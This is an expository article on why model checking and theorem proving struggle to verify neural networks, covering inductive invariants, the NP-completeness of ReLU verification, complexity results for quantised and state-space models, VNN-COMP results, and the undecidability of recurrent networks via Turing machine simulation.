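# Why model checking and theorem proving struggle to verify neural networks with infinite or very large state spaces

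## What do model checking and theorem proving need from a system?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or circuit behaves correctly in every case, including untested ones. It has two main methods. In model checking, a computer searches through everything the system can do. In theorem proving, a person or a program derives correctness from the system's definition, one logical step at a time. Both methods developed around systems that engineers design, such as processors, communication protocols and the software locks that stop two processes from using the same resource at once.

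A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from data, so no engineer ever wrote down why any of them has the value it has. The network still computes by a precise sequence of instructions, so formal verification applies to it in principle, as Bollig observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026). In practice, verification is hardest for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and for adaptive networks, which keep changing their weights while in use. Most of this difficulty comes from what model checking and theorem proving require of a system before they can start.

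### States and steps

Both methods work on a transition system, which consists of a set of states called the state space, one or more of which are marked as starting states, and a rule that gives the possible steps from each state to the next. A state includes everything about the system that can affect what happens later. In an example from *Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019), the state of a traffic light is its current colour. A program's state is the values of all its variables together with the point execution has reached. A run begins in a starting state and follows the steps, and a state is reachable if some run passes through it.

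A two-bit counter has the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it starts at 00 and each step adds one, wrapping round from 11 to 00, all four states are reachable. If each step adds two instead, the counter alternates between 00 and 10. The states 01 and 11 still exist, and the rule still has a step for each of them, but no run from 00 reaches them.

The counter has exactly one next state at every point. Most systems have several possible next states, because the next state also depends on an input or on which of two processes moves first. A proof of correctness has to cover all of these choices.

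### "Never" and "eventually"

Engineers mostly want to prove two kinds of property: safety properties, which state that something never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something eventually happens. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, has a short formula for each. G ¬bad means "the system is not in a bad state now and never will be", and F goal means "the system reaches the goal now or later".

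Suppose 11 is the bad state. The counter that adds one violates G ¬11, and the run 00, 01, 10, 11 is a counterexample. The counter that adds two satisfies G ¬11 because it never reaches 11. If 11 is the goal instead, the first counter meets the requirement and the second fails it.

When a safety property fails, some finite run always shows the failure, and *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) builds this fact into its definitions. Liveness is harder to refute, because after any finite run the goal might still be one step away. The counterexample has to be an endless run, and in a finite system it can always be a loop, like the counter alternating between 00 and 10 without reaching 11.

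### Proof by search

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis independently in France, founded model checking in the early 1980s. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), presents it as an alternative to the older practice of writing correctness proofs by hand, which worked for small programs but did not scale to large ones.

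A simple search can check a safety property. The computer begins with the starting states, adds every state one step away, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If it finds a bad state, it reports the path that led there as a counterexample. If it finds none, the property holds, because it has examined every reachable state. The search must end because the system has finitely many states and every round but the last adds at least one. More complex temporal formulas need more complicated searches, but for one widely used temporal logic the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph and the length of the formula.

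Model checking needs a finite state space, or a finite simplification faithful enough that a proof about it also applies to the real system. Either one must be small enough to search. The user supplies a model and a formula but doesn't have to write a proof. According to Clarke and colleagues, some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples they produce.

### Proof by deduction

Theorem proving works by logical argument from the definitions. Much of this work now uses proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. *VeriBase* (2026) describes these as programs in which users construct proofs with a good deal of automatic help. In Lean, a core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

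The basic argument about a system that runs for ever is induction over steps. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) gives an example in which a whole number starts at 5 and each step squares it. The claim is that the number is always at least 5. This is true at the start, and if it is true at one step, it is true at the next, because the square of a number that is at least 5 is at least 25. The claim therefore holds at every step. The Lean proof takes five short lines, whereas a search through 5, 25, 625, 390,625 and so on would never finish, because every step produces a new state.

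The argument relies on an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step of the system leaves. If the set also contains no bad state, the system is safe. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) sets out these conditions and states that a system is safe exactly when such a set exists. The set need not be finite, so theorem proving can handle infinitely many states, provided that someone finds the invariant.

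That proviso matters because the property to be proved is often true without being inductive. The counter that adds two never reaches 11, but "the state is not 11" is not inductive, since 01 satisfies it and steps to 11. The proof has to use a stronger statement, "the last bit is 0", which holds at the start, remains true after every step and excludes 11.

*Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a suitable invariant may not be obvious even in a system with four yes-or-no variables. In its toy protocol, a dealer can pass a token to a first player only if the game is active, and whether it is active never changes. The first player can pass a token to a second, who starts with none. If the game is inactive, the dealer can pick up tokens freely. The claim is that the dealer and both players never all hold tokens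 at the same time. This is true, but induction on the claim alone fails because of a state in which the game is inactive, both players hold tokens and the dealer has none. The dealer could then pick one up and violate the claim. No run reaches that state, but the proof fails until the invariant excludes it. One invariant that works is "either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none".

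Proving one property of a realistic system can require people to state several others. In *Veil*, Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that checks invariants inside Lean and try it on a locking algorithm that lets only one computer at a time into a critical section. To prove that property, they supply nine others themselves. The tool then automatically confirms that all ten hold at the start and that each of the algorithm's five kinds of action preserves them. They note that when automation is not enough, interactive proofs about large systems take months to years.

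### Three kinds of network

A feedforward network passes an input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a vector b, and applies a simple function f to every entry, giving f(Ax + b). A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Bollig shows a two-layer ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. Bollig also shows a network of the same shape with less tidy weights, which returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. This second network seems to approximate the maximum, but testing a few inputs cannot show how large its error is on others.

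A feedforward network carries nothing over from one input to the next, so on its own it has no state. Questions about it concern a single pass from input to output. If the network steers a car, the state is the car's position, speed and heading.

A recurrent network computes its next hidden state from the current one and the current input:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden state at step t, x(t) is the input, and the matrices W and U and the vector b hold the fixed weights. The system's state is h, a vector of numbers. Katoen's textbook definition allows a transition system to have either finitely many states or as many as there are whole numbers. A vector of real numbers has more possible values than that, so Bollig treats a recurrent network as an infinite automaton.

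A network with a single hidden number h can illustrate an invariant. Suppose h starts at 0 and updates by the rule h(t+1) = ReLU(0.5 h(t) + x(t)), where every input x(t) lies between 0 and 1. Then h always stays between 0 and 2. It starts in that range, and if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. This short proof covers every sequence of allowed inputs and the infinitely many states they can produce.

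In an adaptive network, a learning rule keeps adjusting the weights during use, so W, U and b also depend on t. The hidden state alone no longer determines how the network responds to a given input, so the state must also include the weights and any running averages or other stored values the learning rule uses. These usually far outnumber the entries of h. The arithmetic is also harder, because W(t) h(t) is a product of two changing quantities instead of a fixed matrix times a changing vector.

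### What a method can promise

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always determines whether the property holds. Exhaustive search of a finite state space is both, given enough time and memory. Bounded model checking, which looks for counterexamples only up to a fixed number of steps, is incomplete because when it finds none, either the property holds or the shortest counterexample is longer than the limit. Engineers still use it heavily because it finds bugs fast.

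A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Whether a safe inductive invariant exists is also undecidable for most interesting classes of system, but the question can still be easy for particular systems in those classes. The squaring system, for example, has infinitely many states and an invariant that is easy to find.

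Decidable questions can still take too much time or memory to answer. Complexity theory classifies them by how the time or memory required grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of that length.

- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
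- NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in exponential time, that is, time that may double with every symbol added to the question.

NP lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP. The hardest problems in a class are called complete for it, which is unrelated to the completeness of a method. Bollig proves that even for feedforward ReLU networks, which have no memory, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints leads to an output that meets others. The problem is decidable because each ReLU has only two cases. It outputs zero if its input is negative or zero, and otherwise it passes the input through unchanged. An algorithm can check every combination of cases, but n ReLUs may produce up to 2^n combinations.

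### Three obstacles

Memory adds difficulties of three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar difficulty is the number of states. A computer stores a hidden state in finitely many bits, so a recurrent network in actual use has a finite state space, and exhaustive search could answer any reachability question about it given unlimited time and memory. But a counter with n bits has 2^n states. In Katoen's example, a program with ten locations, three yes-or-no variables and five single-digit variables has 10 × 2^3 × 10^5, or 8 million, states. Adding a 50-bit array multiplies that by 2^50, roughly a million billion, and even a small network holds far more than 50 bits.

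In the mathematical description of a recurrent network, the hidden state ranges over real numbers, so there can be infinitely many states. A search that lists them one by one may never end, however fast the computer. A proof then depends on an invariant, and no general procedure is sure to find one.

The remaining obstacle is that learning can change the transition rule. An invariant is proved for one particular rule. In the one-number network above, h stays below 2 because the weight on h is 0.5. If learning moves that weight to 0.9, h can climb towards 10. If the weight reaches 1, a constant input of 1 raises h by one at every step, without limit. The original proof covers only the network with weight 0.5. If the learning rule can be written down exactly, counting the weights as part of the state makes the transition rule fixed again, but the proof must then hold for every setting of the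 weights that learning could produce from any data that might arrive.

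## Why does even a finite network have too many states to check?

A recurrent network running on a computer has finitely many states, but even a small one has far too many to search. A network with 128 hidden units, each holding a 16-bit number, has a hidden state of 2,048 bits, about as much memory as two or three sentences of plain text. Those bits can take 2^2048 values, or roughly 3 × 10^616. A machine that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

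Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, which computer scientists call the state explosion problem. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a computer a thousand times as fast can search a system with only about ten more bits in the same time.

### Why methods for circuits gain less here

Model checking can sometimes handle very large numbers of states. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues published *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, and later refinements of their technique handled more than 10^120 states. The technique processes whole sets of states at once, representing each set as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that continue in the same way. The set of all 2,048-bit states whose last bit is 0 has 2^2047 members, but its diagram needs only one test.

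The size of a diagram depends on how regular the set is, and engineers tend to design regular circuits. In an adder, for example, each position combines two bits with a carry from the position before. If the bits are in a suitable order, the diagram needs only two cases at each position, carry or no carry.

A hidden unit adds 128 products, each of a weight and a stored number. If the weights are 16-bit integers, the carry from one bit position to the next can take up to about 8 million (128 × 2^16) values, and the diagram may need a separate branch for each. All 128 units read the same hidden state, so a diagram of the whole next state has to track 128 such carries together. The trained weights have no pattern that would make many of these branches merge.

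The other main symbolic method translates the system into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy it. The solver guesses some values, works out which others must follow, and uses any contradiction to rule out similar guesses. This works well when a few guesses determine many other values, but fixing a few terms in a sum of 128 barely restricts the total, so contradictions tend to appear late. The formula is also large, since one step of the network involves 128 × 128 = 16,384 multiplications.

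According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), SAT solvers using such encodings could by then handle networks of decent size if every value was a single bit, which is uncommon in practice. With several bits per number, they could handle only small networks. These were feedforward networks, so each query covered a single pass.

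### One pass through a ReLU network

Deciding whether an allowed input can lead to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints, even though a single pass through the network involves no exploration of states.

Someone who claims that a bad input exists can supply an activation pattern as evidence. The pattern is a list with one bit per ReLU that records whether the ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function, and the claim becomes a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that a computer can test for a solution in polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP. Bollig points out that a network with no ReLUs leads directly to a linear program, so the hardness comes entirely from the choice of pattern.

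To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or X3". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − x replaces x. Adding up these expressions over k clauses gives k exactly when every clause is true.

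An input to a network can also be a fraction such as 0.5, which means nothing in the puzzle. A second piece of network excludes fractions:

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

This is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network can output k, along with a zero for every variable, exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore also solve every 3SAT puzzle, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

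### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Practical tools rarely go through all 2^n patterns. Most use branch and bound, which alternates between estimating the output and splitting the problem.

A small example is a network with inputs x and y between 0 and 1 and output ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). A verification tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A crude estimate bounds each ReLU separately. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. That bound is too weak, so the tool splits the problem into cases. If x ≥ y, the first ReLU equals x − y and the second is zero, so the output is at most 1. If x < y, the first is zero and the second equals y − x, so the output is again at most 1. Two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive could require four cases, but here two are enough because fixing the state of one ReLU also fixes the other.

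A better estimate avoids splitting. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both ReLUs bounds the output by (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2, which equals 1. The x and y terms cancel because the line preserves how each ReLU's output depends on them.

A tool passes these bounding lines through the network layer by layer. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is stable and needs no split. The tool may have to split the others, but it can discard a whole branch of cases once the branch's bounds rule out a bad output. In the worst case, it still has to split nearly every ReLU.

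### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares these tools on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The field had grown by July 2026, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero.

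α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs, won first place. Vibecheck came second. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

The smallest networks had around 100 parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Some VGG-16 problems let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. One set of problems used two vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each, made shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for small sentence classifiers to an average of an hour for one set from the aerospace company Collins.

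Konstantin Kaulen measured how often exact verification finishes. He took six image classifiers trained to make their robustness easier to prove and asked 10,000 questions about each. A typical question was whether changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range could change the answer for a given image. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of the 60,000 questions and timed out on 2,994. On the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 14% of the questions.

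These are good results for an NP-complete problem, but achieving them lowers the classifiers' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the most accurate classifier labelled 85% of ordinary test images correctly, and the tool could certify a correct and robust answer for only 60%. Both networks trained for the larger changes of up to 8/255 labelled fewer than 58% of images correctly.

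### Sigmoid, tanh and an open question

Many recurrent networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. Neither function splits into a finite number of linear cases, so the argument from activation patterns does not apply to them.

The formulas involve exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". He also asked whether this remains true when the statements may contain e^x, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

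Bollig presents a proof that Tarski's problem is equivalent to a verification problem. The networks may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, ln(1 + max(0, z)), and the properties may use any combination of "for all" and "there exists". Statements about networks are easy to translate into Tarski's problem, because y = σ(z), for example, is equivalent to y(1 + e^z) = e^z. To translate the other way, the proof combines the inverses of sigmoid and tanh with the logarithmic ReLU to obtain the ordinary logarithm. Swapping the logarithm's input and output gives the exponential, and adding the logarithms of two positive numbers gives the logarithm of their product, so networks can also express multiplication. Any statement in Tarski's problem can therefore be written as a statement about networks.

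A plain reachability question about one sigmoid network is a special case of the general problem, so the equivalence does not show that it is as hard. But the exact procedure for ReLU networks does not work for this case.

The answer to Tarski's problem depends on whether exponentials can coincide in unexpected ways. A computer can show that two expressions differ by calculating enough digits, but if they agree to a million digits, they may still differ in the next one. Schanuel's conjecture says, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations except those that follow from known rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that if the conjecture is true, the problem has a positive answer. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derives this result again under the same assumption, by giving axioms from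 which every true statement of this kind follows. According to *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026), mathematicians have proved a weak version of the conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists the decidability of real arithmetic with exponentials as a conjecture.

The gap matters less in practice. Verifiers enclose sigmoid and tanh between straight lines, as they do with ReLU, and split the input range where the lines are too loose. On a bounded range of inputs, fine enough splitting proves any property that holds with some margin, and a fine enough search finds a failure if the property fails by a clear margin. Only a property that holds with no margin requires the exact answer.

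### Does rounding make the problem easier?

A physical computer calculates an exponential as a rounded value from a finite set, so exhaustive search could answer every question about a single pass. The same is true of ReLU networks. Many verification results ignore this rounding, which is a weakness, and describe an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers.

In work cited by Henzinger and colleagues, a verifier had proved the ideal version of a network robust, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed inputs that fooled the version running in floating-point arithmetic. In the competition, rounding can also determine whether a counterexample close to the boundary of a property is valid. In 2026 the competition began requiring inputs to meet their constraints exactly. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample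 to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

Rounding is unavoidable in quantised networks because they use low-precision numbers, often of 4 to 8 bits, to save memory and energy. It turns the slope of a ReLU into a staircase. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so methods based on linear programs become extremely slow. Henzinger and colleagues instead improved the translation of the network into logic. They worked out in advance which values could not vary, used as few bits as possible for the others and removed duplicated calculations. Together, these changes made verification up to a thousand times as fast as with earlier tools.

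They also proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder in principle. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) determines which assumptions the result needs. Its results depend on whether the property consists of linear constraints or bit-vector constraints, which can refer to individual bits, and on how the question specifies the number of bits.

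| Network | Linear constraints | Bit-vector constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, no rounding | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already stored in the low-precision format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, to be rounded to a stated fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, to be rounded to a stated floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
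| Exact weights, to be rounded to any stated floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

In the lower three rows, the question specifies the network and, separately, the number of bits to use. The number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the numbers inside the network can be exponentially longer than the question. In the proof by Henzinger and colleagues, a single number is long enough to hold the whole truth table of a logical variable. If the network's weights are already stored with that many bits, those bits count toward the question's length, and the numbers can no longer be exponentially longer than the question.

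Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the networks, since questions about bit-vector constraints alone are in NP, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer constraints. The table suggests that both explanations are incomplete, because the jump to PSPACE requires both bit-vector constraints and a separately stated number of bits. An 8-bit network on an 8-bit chip falls in the second row, where the problem remains NP-complete even with rounding.

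The size of the input can have a similar effect. Graph neural networks take in a network of linked items, such as the accounts on a social media site, and a property may have to hold for graphs of any size. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that verification is then PSPACE-complete even with linear constraints. For a network with memory, the number of steps corresponds to the size of the graph.

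### Finite precision with memory

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, work out what memory adds. State space models are a family of recurrent networks that developers use as an alternative to transformers, the usual design for language models. Each layer updates its hidden state by the rule

h(t) = G(x(t)) h(t−1) + u(x(t))

where the matrix G and the vector u may depend on the current input but not on the hidden state. A small feedforward network then turns h(t) and x(t) into the layer's output. In a time-invariant model, G is the same at every step. In a diagonal model, G can change with the input, but each entry of the hidden state is multiplied only by its own factor.

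The question is whether any input sequence makes the model give a certain output, which Alsmann and Lange call accepting the sequence. Many safety questions have this form, where acceptance represents the bad outcome.

| Restriction | Time-invariant models | Diagonal models |
|---|---|---|
| None, exact numbers | undecidable | undecidable |
| Bits per number grow with the logarithm of the input length | undecidable | undecidable |
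| Input length limited, limit written as a tally | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Input length limited, limit written in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits written as a tally | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits written in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with an exponential amount of memory. If the limit on sequence length is written as a tally, with five strokes for the number five, it is as long as the longest sequence it allows. A proposed sequence is then no longer than the question, so a computer can check it quickly by running the model on it. In binary, a limit of a million symbols takes only 20 digits, so running the model for that many steps takes exponentially long compared with the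 length of the question.

The problem remains undecidable even when precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A counter that goes up by at most one per step needs only that many bits, and counters that can grow without limit are enough for the proof.

With a constant number of bits, the problem becomes decidable because the model's hidden states can take only finitely many values. Suppose a model has L layers, each with d numbers of b bits. All its hidden states together then fill Ldb bits and can take at most 2^(Ldb) values. If the model accepts a longer sequence than that, some combination of hidden states must occur twice. Since the model is in the same state both times, deleting the inputs between the two occurrences leaves a shorter sequence that it also accepts. Repeating this removes all such repetitions, so the shortest accepted sequence can't be very much longer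 than the number of combinations. Alsmann and Lange give the bound 2^(2Ldb), the square of that number.

The argument applies to any recurrent network with finite memory. If the 128-unit network can reach a bad state, it can do so in fewer than 2^2048 steps. Bounded model checking, which searches up to a fixed number of steps, would therefore be complete with that limit, but no computer could finish the search.

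Such a search would need little memory. To check whether a network can get from state A to state B within 2^k steps, a program can try every possible halfway state M and check whether A leads to M and M leads to B within 2^(k−1) steps each. It checks the first half, reuses the memory for the second, and splits each half in the same way. For the 128-unit network, there are 2,048 levels of splitting, and each stores one 256-byte halfway state, for a total of half a megabyte. But the search would take far too long to be practical, because each level tries 2^2048 halfway states. The known methods for the hardest problems in PSPACE typically combine modest memory with enormous running time in this way.

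A shortcut that works for all diagonal models is unlikely. Alsmann and Lange show how to turn any formula of temporal logic over finite sequences into a diagonal model that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula when read backwards. The model's numbers need only six bits, and its number of layers grows only linearly with the size of the formula. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, so deciding whether a diagonal model accepts at least one sequence is at least as hard. The construction needs a G that changes with the input to express "this holds until that does". That may be why time-invariant models have a weaker lower bound in the table, and they could turn out to be easier to check.

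### Hard problems and trained networks

These results all describe the worst case. NP-completeness means that any method will be slow on some networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The proofs use networks built from logic puzzles and temporal formulas, and they don't show how often training produces comparable networks. The competition results suggest that many trained feedforward networks are far easier to verify.

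Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. One set of competition problems comes from Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. It replaces stable ReLUs with ones whose input sign the verifier cannot determine in advance. Training can instead make a network easier to verify. As a result, a verifier may finish one network in seconds and time out on another of similar size and behavior.

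The competition's success rates don't measure how often the tools succeed on trained networks in general, because people choose the problems. For several sets, the proposers removed the questions that a simple bounding method could answer, and for the two small vision transformers they also removed those where an attack found a counterexample. Other proposers shrank or simplified their networks until the tools could handle them.

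For networks with memory, the number of states is an even worse guide to how hard a particular case is to verify. The 2^2048 figure counts every value the bits could take, including those that no run reaches. An invariant can also cover a huge set of states in a single argument. The one-number network that halves its state and adds an input between 0 and 1 always stays between 0 and 2, whether it stores h in 16 bits or 16,000. The proof still holds with rounding to the nearest available value if the format can represent 2 exactly, because a result of at most 2 then never rounds to more than 2.

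## Why is it undecidable what a recurrent network will eventually do?

A recurrent network that calculates with exact numbers can store unlimited information in the digits of a single hidden unit and use those digits as memory to run any computer program. No algorithm can work out in every case what a program will eventually do, so no algorithm can do it for these networks either.

### The halting problem

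A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol under its head. The program then determines what to write there, whether to move one cell left or right, and which of finitely many control states to enter. Given enough steps, a Turing machine can do any computation that a real computer can.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program P and checks whether P stops when given its own text as input. If P stops, D loops forever, and if P runs forever, D stops. When run on its own text, D would then stop exactly when it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot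 exist.

Running the program to see whether it stops gives an answer only if it eventually does. If it is still running after a billion steps, it may stop at the next one or never.

A reduction extends this result to other questions by mechanically turning every halting question into a question of another kind with the same answer. An algorithm for the new kind of question would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist. The proof that turns 3SAT puzzles into ReLU networks is also a reduction, but one in which the translation must be fast.

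### A tape inside a number

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. They stored the machine's tape in the digits of a hidden unit's value.

Ordinary binary digits don't work. The binary fractions 0.0111... and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would share one code. Reading the first bit would also require a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and a network made of continuous functions cannot jump. Siegelmann and Sontag used base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The tape "10" becomes

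3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125

Every tape that begins with 0 now has a code between 1/4 and 1/2, and every tape that begins with 1 has a code between 3/4 and 1. A continuous function has the gap from 1/2 to 3/4 in which to rise. Write clip(z) for the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The first bit of the tape with code x is then

clip(4x − 2)

The network reads the first bit by computing 4x − 2 and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. For x = 0.8125, 4x − 2 is 1.25, which clips to 1. If the tape begins with 0, 4x − 2 is at most 0, so the result is 0. The network removes a leading 1 by computing 4x − 3, which here leaves 0.25, the code of "0". It removes a leading 0 by computing 4x − 1. It puts a bit b on the front by computing x/4 + (2b + 1)/4, so putting a 1 in front of "0" turns 0.25 back into 0.8125.

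A Turing machine's head moves in both directions, so the network needs two such numbers. One stores the symbols from the head rightwards, and the other stores the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. Suppose the head is on the first symbol of "10" with nothing to its left, and the program replaces the 1 with a 0 and moves right. The network removes the leading 1 from the right-hand number, which falls from 0.8125 to 0.25. It then adds a 0 to the front of the left-hand number, which rises from 0 to 0.25.

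The network must also choose between the rules of the program. It can use a switch s that is 1 when a rule applies and 0 otherwise. For any value v between 0 and 1,

ReLU(v + s − 1)

equals v if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The network can therefore compute the result of every rule, let through only the one that applies, and add them up.

The clip function is the difference of two ReLUs, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018) use this to adapt the construction to ReLU networks, replacing each clipped unit with two ReLU units. They report that Siegelmann and Sontag's design uses 886 hidden units to simulate any Turing machine, at one network step per machine step.

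One unit is 1 when the machine halts and 0 at all other times. Whether that unit ever reaches 1 is a reachability question, and it has the same answer as whether the machine halts, so reachability is undecidable for recurrent networks.

Undecidability limits theorem proving as well as model checking. Suppose every safe network had a certificate of safety, such as an inductive invariant in some fixed notation, that a sound checker could confirm. A program could then decide reachability by alternating between running the network for one more step and checking the next certificate on a list of all possible ones, until it found either a failure or a proof. Since reachability is undecidable, some safe networks have no such certificate, whatever the notation. The set of states that such a network can reach is still an invariant, but the checker cannot confirm any description of it.

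### Networks that predict text

Siegelmann and Sontag's network can keep computing for any number of steps after it has read its input. Chen and colleagues study networks without this extra computing time. These networks read one symbol per step, immediately give a probability for each possible next symbol, and stop when the text ends. Language models built from recurrent networks work this way.

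A recurrent language model is consistent if the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. An inconsistent model gives some probability to texts that never end. Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is undecidable, using a network whose alphabet has one letter, *a*, and an end marker. The network simulates one step of a Turing machine per letter. Until the machine halts, the score for ending the text falls by one at every step and the score for another *a* rises by one. If the machine never halts, the probability of ending shrinks so fast that all finite texts together have a probability below 15%. If the machine halts, the score for ending then climbs by two per step and eventually overtakes the other, so the text is certain to end. The model is therefore consistent exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

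The same network shows that finding the most probable text can be impossible. If the machine never halts, no text has a probability above 0.12, but if it halts, some text has a probability of at least 0.25. An algorithm that could tell whether any text's probability exceeds 0.12 would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Whether any text has a probability above c becomes decidable for models already known to be consistent. A program can list all texts and add up their probabilities until it finds such a text or the total exceeds 1 − c, which leaves less than c for the remaining texts. But no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable text. The problem is NP-complete when restricted to texts of polynomial length.

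### A proof from probabilities

Bollig proves undecidability using probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced, instead of a Turing machine inside the network. A probabilistic finite automaton has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. At each letter, it moves to a state at random, with probabilities fixed by the letter and its current state. The probability that it accepts a word is the probability that it is in a final state after reading the whole word.

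A recurrent network can track these probabilities exactly by using its hidden state to list the probability of being in each of the automaton's states. Reading a letter multiplies the list by that letter's matrix. The automaton has one matrix per letter, but the network has only one matrix, W, for its hidden state. Bollig solves this by copying the automaton's states so that each state can be entered by only one letter, which lets all the matrices fit into W without overlapping. Each hidden unit has a bias of −1, and the input letter adds 1 to the units that belong to that letter. Those units receive their correct probabilities. The others receive a probability minus 1, which is never positive, so ReLU sets them to zero.

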